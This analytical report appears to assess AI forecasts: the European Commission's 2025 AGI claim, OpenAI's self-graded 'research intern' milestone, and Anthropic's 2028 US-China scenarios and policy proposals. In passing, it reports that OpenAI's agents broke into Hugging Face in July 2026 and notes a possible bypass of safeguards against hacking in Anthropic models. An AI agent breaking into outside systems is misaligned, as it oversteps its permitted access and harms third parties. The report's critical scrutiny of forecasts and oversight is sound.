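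Their other examples are weaker. They mention nearly €200 million that the Commission paid Amazon and Microsoft for cloud computing, but those payments ran from 2020 to 2024, before the speech. They also mention about €7 million over three years for the Commission's in-house chatbot, but an office might want a chatbot for drafting documents whether or not AI ever reasons like a person.

Even for the gigafactories, the Commission had other reasons, such as competitiveness and dependence on foreign suppliers, and von der Leyen had announced the scheme in Paris in February 2025. The plan contains no date for AGI, and the Commission didn't act as though it had one in mind. It had promised the official call for gigafactories by the end of 2025 but launched it in July 2026, with €10 billion of public money for up to seven sites, according to The National's *Don't be a spectator* (2026). If the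 Commission had really expected human-level reasoning in 2026, it would have had little use for a data centre that nobody had started to build by then.

Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) think AGI could come soon enough to need serious planning, but their study for RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, found that existing EU strategies were not prepared for it. The available evidence therefore suggests that the idea of imminent AGI influenced the wording of a plan and a speech, but it doesn't show that the 2026 date changed any spending.

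### Was the Commission right to rely on these sources?

The letter's signatories treated the sentence as wrong because of its source. The Commission defended the sentence by replying that progress had been fast, but did not address where it came from. The source alone does not show whether the date is wrong, since a poor source can be right and even a careful, disinterested one can be off by decades.

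Asking the developers made sense because academic researchers had never seen the systems and so could not have supplied the impartial evidence the signatories wanted. This argument supports asking Amodei and Altman, though it is less convincing for Huang, who knows what customers order but does not build the leading models.

The Commission's mistake was to present claims by interested parties as the view of a public institution. Because von der Leyen said "we expect," listeners had no reason to discount the developers' claims. The World Health Organization had left readers of its 2004 influenza guidelines in much the same position by not publishing its experts' ties to drug makers. Von der Leyen could have said instead that some company heads expected human-level reasoning within a year or two and that other experts expected it later.

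The speech may also have compared estimates of two different things. It is unclear who thought in 2019 or 2020 that AI would "approach human reasoning" around 2050. If the older estimate was for AI that could do everything people do, and the newer one was for AI that reasons well on some problems, part of the 24-year shift comes from the change of definition.

The companies' dates could be checked independently. Between July and November 2025, Negele and colleagues reviewed about 300 documents, including expert surveys and forecasting models, then asked whether shortages of computing power, data or better algorithms would stop progress. They defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work, and concluded that it could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, "or potentially earlier". Their introduction quoted von der Leyen's sentence as a sign that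 senior politicians now took short timelines seriously. They did not base their own dates on it, but a less careful reader could easily mistake a president's repetition of a company's forecast for a second opinion.

According to the news site Science Business, the Commission's research commissioner also appeared to cite a discredited study about AI in another speech, and the article that the Commission offered in support did not mention the effect she had claimed.

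The Commission has since convened its own experts. Its AI Office held the first meeting of an Expert Forum on Frontier AI in April 2026, and members assessed where the technology was heading (European Commission, *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings*). But the Commission still turns to industry. In June 2026, 41 centre-left members of the European Parliament questioned von der Leyen's choice of Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chairman of Siemens, as envoy for industrial AI (Bertuzzi, 2026, *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions*).

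### How the forecasts fared in 2026

The scientists wrote in their letter that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning, according to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*. At the time, Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, was calling language models a dead end, according to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*.

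Events over the following year counted against that view, above all in mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Anthropic had an obvious interest in announcing such a result, but others could check it because the proof was in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

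*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. The previous record for a whole year was four. Mathematicians had expected the change, and more than 2,300 people have endorsed a declaration on how their field should respond to automated proofs (Leiden University, 2026).

Anthropic's first property includes disciplines other than mathematics. In computer science, Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal Claude model found, without human input, the core of a surprisingly fast method for a famous logic problem. Biology and engineering are harder to judge, because a computer can check a proof in days while a new drug needs years of trials.

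AI agents now largely have the second property. OpenAI's personal agents browse the web, send email and make purchases through their users' accounts, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026).

The evidence on long, independent work is mixed. The core of the logic result needed no human input, but Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until late in the work. FrontierCode 2.0 tests whether a software project's maintainer would accept changes written by AI. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it, the best result in the comparison Anthropic published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

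*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that the best general-purpose model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at controlling a simulated humanoid robot. This may be enough to meet Anthropic's requirement for the physical world, which was only an ability to control such equipment, with no standard of reliability.

By early December 2026, AI had met parts of Anthropic's definition and come close on others, and the forecast period runs into 2027. That is a strong record for a claim that many experts had attributed to marketing. It is harder to establish whether any single system has all four properties, partly because developers keep their strongest models to themselves. Anthropic may know before anyone else, and it has a stake in the answer.

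Von der Leyen's forecast can't be scored in this way, because "approach human reasoning" has no clear threshold, so readers supplied their own. MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) reported the claim as AI reaching human-level reasoning, and a columnist at TechCentral.ie did much the same. A post on the forum LessWrong, *President of European Commission expects human-level AI*, also took it that way, though a commenter there thought she was only moving towards earlier dates in general.

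The Commission can use the weaker reading and cite the Riemann hypothesis as evidence that AI did more than approach human reasoning. Its critics can cite the coding and robot tests to argue that, on the stronger reading, AI is still unreliable at some work that people do routinely. Both descriptions of 2026 are accurate, and neither side has to retract anything it said in 2025.

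## OpenAI's roadmap to an automated AI researcher

Von der Leyen's forecast was hard to score because it had no clear threshold. OpenAI's research roadmap gives a month for each target, and in September 2026 the company said it had met one. But OpenAI had also decided what the target meant, paid for the work and measured the result.

### The targets of October 2025

Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, announced on a livestream in October 2025 that OpenAI aimed to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Both are steps towards recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems helps to build a better one.

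Altman said "we think it is plausible" that OpenAI would meet these dates, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. That is a weak forecast, since plausible things often fail to happen. A reporter at The Information nonetheless took Pachocki's version as a "very specific prediction", and by September 2026 OpenAI was saying that it had reached its goal of creating the intern. A company that words its forecasts this way can take credit if it succeeds and deny having promised anything if it fails.

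OpenAI can also spend money to make its roadmap come true. In the same presentation, Altman said that OpenAI had committed about $1.4 trillion to infrastructure, enough for roughly 30 gigawatts of computing capacity, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. In July 2026, OpenAI's Mark Chen told The Information that OpenAI's researchers would soon spend as much on Codex, its coding agent, as the company spends on hiring researchers. Spending on this scale makes success more likely, so OpenAI's dates deserve more weight than the same dates from someone without a laboratory.

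But a roadmap can also help raise the money. OpenAI announced a corporate restructuring and a revised agreement with Microsoft on the day of the livestream, and Lehane asked the White House for 100 gigawatts a year in the same month. Investors had more reason to fund OpenAI, and officials had more reason to grant its request, if AI was about to speed up its own development.

### What counts as a research intern

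In March 2026, halfway to the deadline, Pachocki explained the intern target in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026). OpenAI wanted a system to which people could delegate tasks that would take a person a few days. The news site Hvylya summarised the interview as a promise of a system that would handle small research problems "by itself".

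On 6 September, OpenAI declared the target met in *Research acceleration* (2026) and gave a longer definition of an intern. An intern was now a system able to do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take an experienced person a few days. Pachocki's sentence in March had not included "well-defined" or "under human direction". Human interns have supervisors and usually get well-defined tasks, so OpenAI may only have spelled out what it had always meant, but outsiders can't rule out that it fitted the wording to the results.

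The definition also doesn't specify a success rate. A system that finishes one in ten three-day tasks and a system that finishes nine in ten both "can" carry out such tasks, but only the second would be much use as an intern.

The 2028 target may be getting easier too. The Decoder described it in 2025 as a fully autonomous researcher and in March 2026 as a system of many agents that could tackle complex problems independently. In September OpenAI said it wanted an automated researcher that "can work under human supervision". The earlier descriptions are journalists' summaries, so the change may be smaller than it looks.

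### The evidence OpenAI published

OpenAI said it had reached the intern target "according to our measurements". It published a follow-up on 18 November, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026). The table combines figures from the September post with November figures reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

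| Measure | September report | November report |
|---|---|---|
| Agent running time for each human workday, in eight-hour workdays | 3.1 in mid-August | 5.7 in October |
| Median researcher's daily agent use, at list prices | Over $600 in mid-August | $2,400 in October |
| Daily use at the 90th percentile | Over $7,000 | $23,000 |
| Tasks that take a person 2–4 hours | Success rates generally rose from January to July | 46% completed without help in October, up from 23% in March |
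| Tasks that take a person 4–8 hours | Over half of successes needed at least one human intervention | 35% completed without help in October, up from 13% in March |

Running time and spending measure how much OpenAI uses its agents, not what the agents produce. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed experiment still adds a workday to the total. OpenAI can also raise both figures at will by giving its staff more computing power. Kahn (2026) lost this distinction in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, which told *Fortune*'s readers that the agents produced more than three days of "research output" for every day that humans worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out that OpenAI had not shown this.

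Task success is closer to what the definition requires. For the September report, OpenAI had an AI agent classify researchers' requests by outcome, and measured difficulty by how long a person would probably need. OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. If 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, this method gives a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The longest tasks with a figure in the report's text take four to eight hours, so the text does not show how often agents finish work that takes a few days.

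Some of the best evidence was that researchers asked for help less often. Several teams had held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments, and attendance fell so far in 2026 that one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer requests in a main technical support channel. This evidence didn't depend on AI grading. It suggests that agents are good at troubleshooting, though troubleshooting is only part of an intern's job.

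OpenAI acknowledged much of this uncertainty. It called its measurements preliminary and said that the overall pace of research probably wouldn't rise as fast as they did. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI noted that its computing power had also grown. In the report, "researcher" means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure. People still set the priorities, and agents did very little high-level planning.

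### Do the November figures fit the definition?

The November figures seem at first to contradict the September claim. If agents fail at more than half of the tasks that take a person two to four hours, it is hard to see how they could do work that takes days.

However, the 46% covers tasks that agents finished without help, while the definition allows human direction. OpenAI had said in September that over half of the successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. If that were still true in October, the 35% of these tasks that agents finished alone would be less than half of all successes. Agents would then have completed more than 70% with or without help, which would be respectable for an intern. This estimate is rough because OpenAI changed its method between the reports and agents may have needed less help by October.

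It is more doubtful that agents can complete tasks that take several days. In October, agents' success rate fell by about a quarter, from 46% to 35%, as the typical task length doubled from about three hours to six. If each further doubling had the same effect, agents would finish about 20% of tasks that take 24 hours, or three working days, on their own, and more with human help. The real figure could be higher or lower, and only OpenAI has the records to work it out.

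How capable the agents appear depends heavily on the success rate required. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) used OpenAI's November data to examine how long a task agents can complete 80% of the time. Extrapolating from benchmark results gave 26.7 hours on 1 September, which Naam says is 133 times the figure for OpenAI's own work, implying about 12 minutes for that work. The same agents could therefore pass as interns on tasks of several hours or fall short on anything over 15 minutes, depending on how reliable an intern has to be.

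Agents succeeded without help on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. The overall success rate therefore depends on which tasks researchers delegate. If they delegated only these two kinds, the same agents would succeed about 36% of the time when a fifth of the tasks were monitoring, and 68% when four-fifths were. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so part of the rise from 23% to 46% may have come from people learning which tasks to hand over.

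OpenAI's claim is therefore believable if a system can count as an intern even when it has help and often fails. OpenAI has not shown that it met the stricter standard of reliably completing tasks that take several days.

### What an outsider would need

Gear Live (2026) noted that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and "published the grade". An outsider would need three things to check that grade, and OpenAI has not supplied them.

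A definition fixed in advance matters most. OpenAI could have written in October 2025 that agents would complete 60% of well-defined research tasks lasting three days, with no more than two human interventions in each. Readers could have argued about whether 60% was enough, but they would have known what to look for. OpenAI still has more than a year to publish such a definition for March 2028.

An outsider would also need to choose the sample of tasks. Researchers presumably hand over the work they expect agents to do well, so a fair sample would include work they kept for themselves. The outsider would need to see the failures and unclear cases to tell whether agents got small details wrong or misunderstood the research. A success rate alone doesn't show whether an agent fails visibly or returns wrong answers that look right. Some of the researchers OpenAI interviewed for the November report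 complained about "AI slop" and criticised the agents' research judgement.

Tests run entirely from outside are a poor substitute. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that most benchmarks of AI research have no human baseline, or have one only for eight or 40 hours of work. The benchmark problems also often differ from the work at leading companies. Experiments that accurately compare researchers with and without AI are very hard to run. Outside testers can also have their own commitments. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* found that open-ended research was still difficult for leading agents. Its authors are known for their position on self-improving AI. They disclosed that this could affect their work, and they want to include people who disagree with them in future tests.

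METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, shows what a closer check could look like. METR estimated that Anthropic's results on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. But there was no control group, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The public cannot see that evidence and must trust METR's reading of it, though this is still better than having only Anthropic's word.

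The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took METR's result as a sign that full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on LessWrong, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from OpenAI's November charts, because researchers' use of agents had risen sharply since July but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. More experiments do not necessarily mean more progress, so neither reading is conclusive.

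### Pauses and public tracking

OpenAI published much of the evidence its critics use. It reported low success rates along with high ones. Naam used these figures to argue that AI is far less capable than famous forecasts imply, and he credits the company with setting the standard for transparency. In the November report, researchers attributed a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra to people, not agents. OpenAI would have had good reason to leave this out if it cared only about making its roadmap look successful.

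The September report also described how safety problems had slowed the work. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. On 7 August it placed further restrictions on Astra because of the model's possible hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved most of that computing power to other models. Those models had been using about three times as much as the Astra-class models, so a 17.2% rise in their allocation offset about 85% of the cut.

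This is awkward for OpenAI, because it means that pausing one model may hardly slow the company down. A government would need to know this before writing a law about pauses, and only OpenAI could have provided the information.

OpenAI says that it and its competitors should be required to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Days after the September report, it asked Congress for mandatory testing, independent assessment and incident reporting (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Pachocki wrote in an essay that outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies should enforce the safety frameworks that companies now follow voluntarily. These proposals would place real burdens on OpenAI, but they could also help it, because a disclosure rule would bind competitors that publish less. Naam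 names Anthropic as one of those competitors.

Public tracking alone would not stop companies from grading their own work. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic counts Claude as leading a task when it completes most of the task from a broad instruction under human supervision, and Claude produced some of the ratings behind the figure. The 26% is not comparable with OpenAI's 46%. A tracking law would need to set common definitions and let someone outside the companies check the records.

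### The 2028 date in Congress

Daniel Kokotajlo, a critic of OpenAI, gave the US Senate a date close to the company's own. He forecast AI progress at OpenAI, resigned partly because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly, and now leads the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit. On 30 September 2026 he told a subcommittee that AI companies might automate the whole research process "any year now", and put the chance at about 50% by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo's *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).

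The estimate was Kokotajlo's own, and his spoken statement did not mention OpenAI's target. Senators could still easily take the two dates as confirming each other. OpenAI is aiming for March 2028 but has not said how likely it is to succeed. Kokotajlo puts the chance of success at 50% by December 2028, nine months later.

He also asked the government to make companies shift computing power away from automating AI research. By recent estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of their computing power for research and development, and he suggested 10% as an example. OpenAI currently benefits with investors if it defines "automated AI researcher" loosely and announces that it has one early. If Congress passed a limit that took effect once a company had an automated AI researcher, OpenAI would instead benefit from a strict definition and a late announcement, so lawmakers would have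 to write their own definition.

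## Anthropic's two scenarios for the United States and China in 2028

Anthropic's *2028*, published on 14 May 2026, describes two ways the competition over AI between the United States and China could turn out, and recommends three policies to bring about the better one. Its advice is mainly for governments, whereas OpenAI's roadmap set targets for OpenAI itself. US President Donald Trump was visiting China at the time and Congress was debating controls on chip exports, as The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* pointed out.

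### The scenarios and the policies

Both scenarios depend on Anthropic's forecast, which expects "transformative AI systems to have arrived" by 2028. Anthropic compares these systems to a country of geniuses in a data centre, and gives no probability that they will arrive by then. It argues that the countries that lead in AI will set the rules for the technology, and that the Chinese Communist Party would use a lead to automate repression and strengthen its army.

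In the large-lead scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and the gap is growing. When an American company releases a much better model in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Most of the world uses American AI, and democracies use the extra time to agree on rules.

In the near-parity scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones, and China makes up for the gap by adopting them faster in its economy and armed forces. Its hackers get into more foreign infrastructure, and Huawei and Alibaba run cheap data centres across much of the developing world.

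Anthropic says that three policies would help to bring about the large lead:

1. **Tighter export controls.** Under these rules, companies need a government licence to sell certain goods abroad. The United States uses them to keep the best AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. Anthropic wanted more money for catching smugglers. It also wanted to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in foreign data centres, which the law allowed because it covered the sale of chips and not remote access to them.
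2. **Action against distillation.** A developer distils a model by collecting its answers to many questions and training another model on them, which costs far less than matching the original from scratch. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account. It wanted Congress to make clear that this is illegal.
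3. **Promotion of American AI abroad.** If other countries adopt American chips and models now, Chinese suppliers will find it harder to win them over later.

### How the scenarios favour the policies

In the large-lead scenario, the government adopts the policies and nearly everything goes well. Chinese chipmakers stay years behind, the economy booms and talented scientists move to America. In the near-parity scenario, the government fails to act or loosens the existing controls, and nearly everything goes badly. Anthropic describes no future in which the government adopts the policies and China catches up anyway, or one in which it does little and the United States stays well ahead.

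Readers need those missing futures to judge how much the policies would help. If the chance of a large lead were 60% with the policies and 40% without them, adopting them would raise it by 20 percentage points. Readers who see only Anthropic's two scenarios could easily conclude that the policies alone determine the outcome. Anthropic itself claims only that if governments act, "it may be possible to lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months.

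The introduction is also more alarming than the near-parity scenario itself. It describes Chinese companies "catching up to the frontier and even overtaking America" if Washington does not act, but in the full scenario they are still a few months behind. Anthropic estimated that the American lead in May 2026 was "at least several months", so the scenario roughly continues that gap, with much more powerful AI on both sides.

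### Did the date slip?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who translates Chinese writing on AI, criticized the paper in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an article in his newsletter, ChinAI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ding asks, "Why did we go from 2026 to 2028?" He says he has heard since 2017 that such AI is two years away, and he expects next year's paper to give the date as 2030.

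The wording of the paper doesn't support this charge. AI that arrives in 2026 or 2027 will have arrived by 2028, so the new statement is compatible with the old one and with the date Anthropic gave the White House in March 2025. Anthropic also wrote that this level of AI "may be close at hand", which doesn't sound like a postponement. A stronger complaint would be that Anthropic never said whether its earlier date still stood. If a company names a later year each time without confirming or withdrawing the last one, it is hard to hold the company to any of them.

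### How fast AI spreads

Ding's objection about speed is stronger. Anthropic claims that a government can deploy a new AI capability, such as better control of drone swarms, in "weeks, not years". Ding has studied more than ten earlier technologies with uses across the economy and found that they took much longer to spread. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mostly through communications, transport and logistics rather than new weapons. According to Ding, Anthropic's source for "weeks" is a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where armies have shortened the cycle of developing and testing equipment.

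He also cites an experiment in which three OpenAI engineers built a product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor work by the AI, and they had to reorganise their jobs around supervising it. Ding argues that an army or an economy would need far longer to make such changes.

The best reply came from a newsletter reader, who objected in a comment that Ding barely considers AI that speeds up its own development. People had to redesign factories for electric motors, but AI agents may be able to do much of the work of putting AI to use, and they can use the computers that offices already have.

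The speed of adoption probably varies by use. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month with access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model very good at finding software flaws, than in all of 2025. An intelligence agency could use such a model for attack almost as quickly, since it would need no new factories and few newly trained troops. A timescale of "weeks" is therefore believable for hacking, but Anthropic has not shown that it applies to supply lines, tanks or hospitals. Ding also has a stake, because much of his academic reputation rests on the theory that technologies spread slowly.

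How soon AI changes the balance of power affects whether chip controls are worth having. The controls limit China's computing power now, but they also encourage China to build its own chip industry, which takes years. If AI changes the balance of power by 2028, the United States benefits before China has built much of that industry. Ding argues that if the change takes ten years or more, China's new industry matters more and the early limit on its computing power matters less.

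### Four futures from two questions

Ding wrote that he would sketch other scenarios himself if he had unlimited time. A simple way to start is to combine the questions of whether the American lead is large and whether AI spreads quickly through armies and economies.

| | AI spreads within months | AI spreads over a decade or more |
|---|---|---|
| **US models 12–24 months ahead** | Anthropic's large-lead scenario | Rivals may get equally good models before the leader has made much use of its own |
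| **US models a few months ahead** | Anthropic's near-parity scenario | The country that is better at putting AI to use comes out ahead |

Anthropic develops only the two fast futures. In the slow ones, a lead in models can shrink, grow or even reverse by the time anyone uses them:

US lead in use = US lead in models + China's adoption time − US adoption time

If American models are 18 months ahead and both countries take a month to adopt a new capability, the United States finishes adopting it 18 months before China. With the same lead in models, if adoption takes ten years in the United States and eight in China, China finishes six months earlier (18 + 96 − 120 = −6). If adoption takes 12 years in China, the American lead grows to 42 months. When adoption is slow, a modest difference in how quickly countries adopt AI can outweigh the whole lead that Anthropic wants to secure.

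Anthropic partly accepts this. It treats domestic adoption as a separate part of the competition and warns that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster. Ding expects China to adopt them more slowly, because Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the rate that American businesses do.

If AI advances slowly, chip controls would still have some effect, since it takes chips to run AI as well as to train it, but China would have more time to make its own. Promoting American AI abroad might remain more useful, because it is aimed at adoption. Action against distillation would matter less, because the lead it protects would be less important.

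### Futures outside the grid

The United States could also have a large lead in AI but be unable to control the AI it builds. Anthropic argues that a close race with China would push companies to release models without proper safety work. But in its large-lead scenario, several leading American companies would still be competing with one another. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, when the United States was already ahead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances. If it couldn't, chip controls and limits on distillation might keep the most dangerous systems in fewer hands, but promoting exports would spread them.

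The two governments might instead agree to slow down. The day after the paper appeared, Trump told reporters that he and President Xi Jinping had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails", according to MEXC's *Anthropic warns human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Anthropic says it supports safety talks with Chinese experts and thinks they would go best if America had a large lead. Ding replies that harsher chip controls would undermine cooperation, especially if inspectors came to rely on the chips to verify an agreement. A large lead could give Washington bargaining power or convince Beijing that any agreement would keep China in second place.

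Anthropic soon took a slowdown more seriously. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower AI development and proposed three steps, the last of which was for democracies to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. In December, he said he would back a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, according to Betz's *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026). EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reported that he doubted such an agreement would last and preferred other ways to slow AI worldwide, including chip controls and limits on distillation.

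In May, Anthropic recommended these two policies as a way to stay ahead, and by December Amodei was also recommending them as a way to slow down. A policy that helps in several futures is more likely to prove useful than one that helps in only one. However, both policies slow China without restraining American companies, so they would reduce the danger from the most advanced models only if those companies used the extra time to slow down too.

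Power could also end up with a handful of companies. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, fears a society in which a tiny minority has the best AI and everyone else has only weak versions. Liu especially distrusts Anthropic with that power, according to *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026). In the large-lead scenario, a "small number of AI labs" have the most capable models, and Anthropic does not treat this as a problem. Its policies would make this outcome more likely, because they restrict the companies that offer cheap alternatives.

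### How large is the lead?

Independent estimates support Anthropic's account of the hardware. Anthropic had cited an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce 4% as much computing power as NVIDIA in 2026. In September, Somala and Bye (2026) estimated the same ratio in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. They put NVIDIA's output at roughly 25 times Huawei's and thought Huawei was unlikely to catch up by 2030.

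Another Epoch AI study used satellite images to estimate the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, found that Horinger had about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. They expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

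These comparisons leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report based on the *South China Morning Post*, put this capacity at the equivalent of a million NVIDIA H100 chips in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. China's disadvantage was therefore smaller than Huawei's output suggests.

The gap between US and Chinese models is much narrower than the gap in hardware, and estimates of the model gap come from people with a stake in the answer. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, said in July that the United States was six to nine months ahead on average. He added that without distillation it could have been "a year to 18 months ahead", according to Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*.

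Talking among themselves in October, DeepSeek's researchers put the gap at about three to six months and thought it could widen to nine if distillation became impossible. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, took these figures from a report by The Information. The researchers were not trying to persuade American officials, so their view that distillation matters is useful support for Anthropic. But nine months is short of the 12 to 24 in the large-lead scenario. The comparison isn't quite fair to Anthropic, because the DeepSeek estimate covered only distillation and Anthropic also wanted to restrict chips.

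Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* that three years of chip controls failed to open a lasting American lead and may have pushed China into developing cheaper models that it then gave away. Anthropic instead attributes the narrow gap to leaks in the controls. Both accounts fit the record up to mid-2026, a period when Chinese companies could still smuggle chips, rent them and distil American models. They differ over what would happen if those leaks were closed.

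Graylin and Rosenwasser also point out that after Washington allowed limited sales of H200 chips, Beijing discouraged its companies from buying them, although they were better than the Chinese chips available. They take this as a sign that China is not sprinting towards human-level AI. Beijing's response also weakens the near-parity scenario, in which looser controls help China to catch up, because Beijing may turn down some of the chips on offer. But the heavy use of rented chips shows that Chinese companies wanted American hardware, even if their government preferred them not to use it.

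### Anthropic's interests and the Chinese response

When a reporter asked about AI cooperation on 15 May, China's foreign ministry said that all parties should develop AI "for good and for all" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on May 15, 2026*, 2026). No one at the press conference mentioned Anthropic's paper. Tang and Hu's *Anthropic's Bid to Curb China's AI Sector Serves Its Own Business Interests* (2026), published in the state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, dismissed the paper's arguments as a defence of the company's commercial position.

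A longer reply, Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), accused Anthropic of trying to make its technology look superior, weaken its competitors and win sales abroad. The newspaper cited an analysis in which Anthropic's models cost two to three times as much to use as comparable ones from OpenAI, and dozens of times as much as DeepSeek's.

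Each of the three policies would help Anthropic's business, and investors would probably pay more for a company whose cheapest rivals were falling behind. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public by September. Chip controls could also leave more chips for American buyers, including Anthropic.

But the newspaper speaks for a government with its own interest in ending the controls. It also did not show that Chinese companies had stopped distilling American models or no longer needed American chips. Anthropic, by contrast, quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying such chips "huge, really huge".

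Some of Anthropic's interests point the other way. It gives up any revenue from Chinese users by cutting them off, and Chhabra said it was closing millions of accounts linked to distillation each week. It also has to stay on good terms with suppliers such as NVIDIA, which had its own reasons to want Chinese customers. In the paper, Anthropic praised NVIDIA and other chipmakers by name and criticized smugglers, loopholes and Chinese developers. That may be an accurate account of the problem, but it is also the one least likely to offend a supplier.

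The paper may also have too few outside critics. Ding says that many of the people best qualified to challenge it hope to work for Anthropic or already do, including former Biden administration officials who shaped AI policy and now work there. If so, Anthropic's money affects both who writes its scenarios and who is available to check them.

### What Washington did next

The US government had begun to move toward Anthropic's position before the paper came out. In April the White House accused China of stealing from American AI companies "on an industrial scale", and Beijing denied it (Zhou, 2026, *China urges US to abandon bias following AI IP claims*). A House committee had also unanimously approved a bill on distillation by then.

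The next big step, a Commerce Department order on 12 June, hurt Anthropic. It required the company to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a possible way around their safeguards against hacking. Graylin and Rosenwasser call this the first use of US export controls on an AI model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew the models for everyone. The government later reversed the order, but the models were off the market for twenty days, according to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (2026).

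Anthropic had asked for limits on Chinese developers, not on all foreigners, and the June order, which cut off foreign customers, was the opposite of promoting American AI abroad. The Chinese researcher Liu Shaoshan later described the risk for a company that talks this way about its product. Once people believe that AI decides national security, Liu said, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Nothing suggests that the paper led to the order, but Anthropic was in a weak position to argue that its models were ordinary exports.

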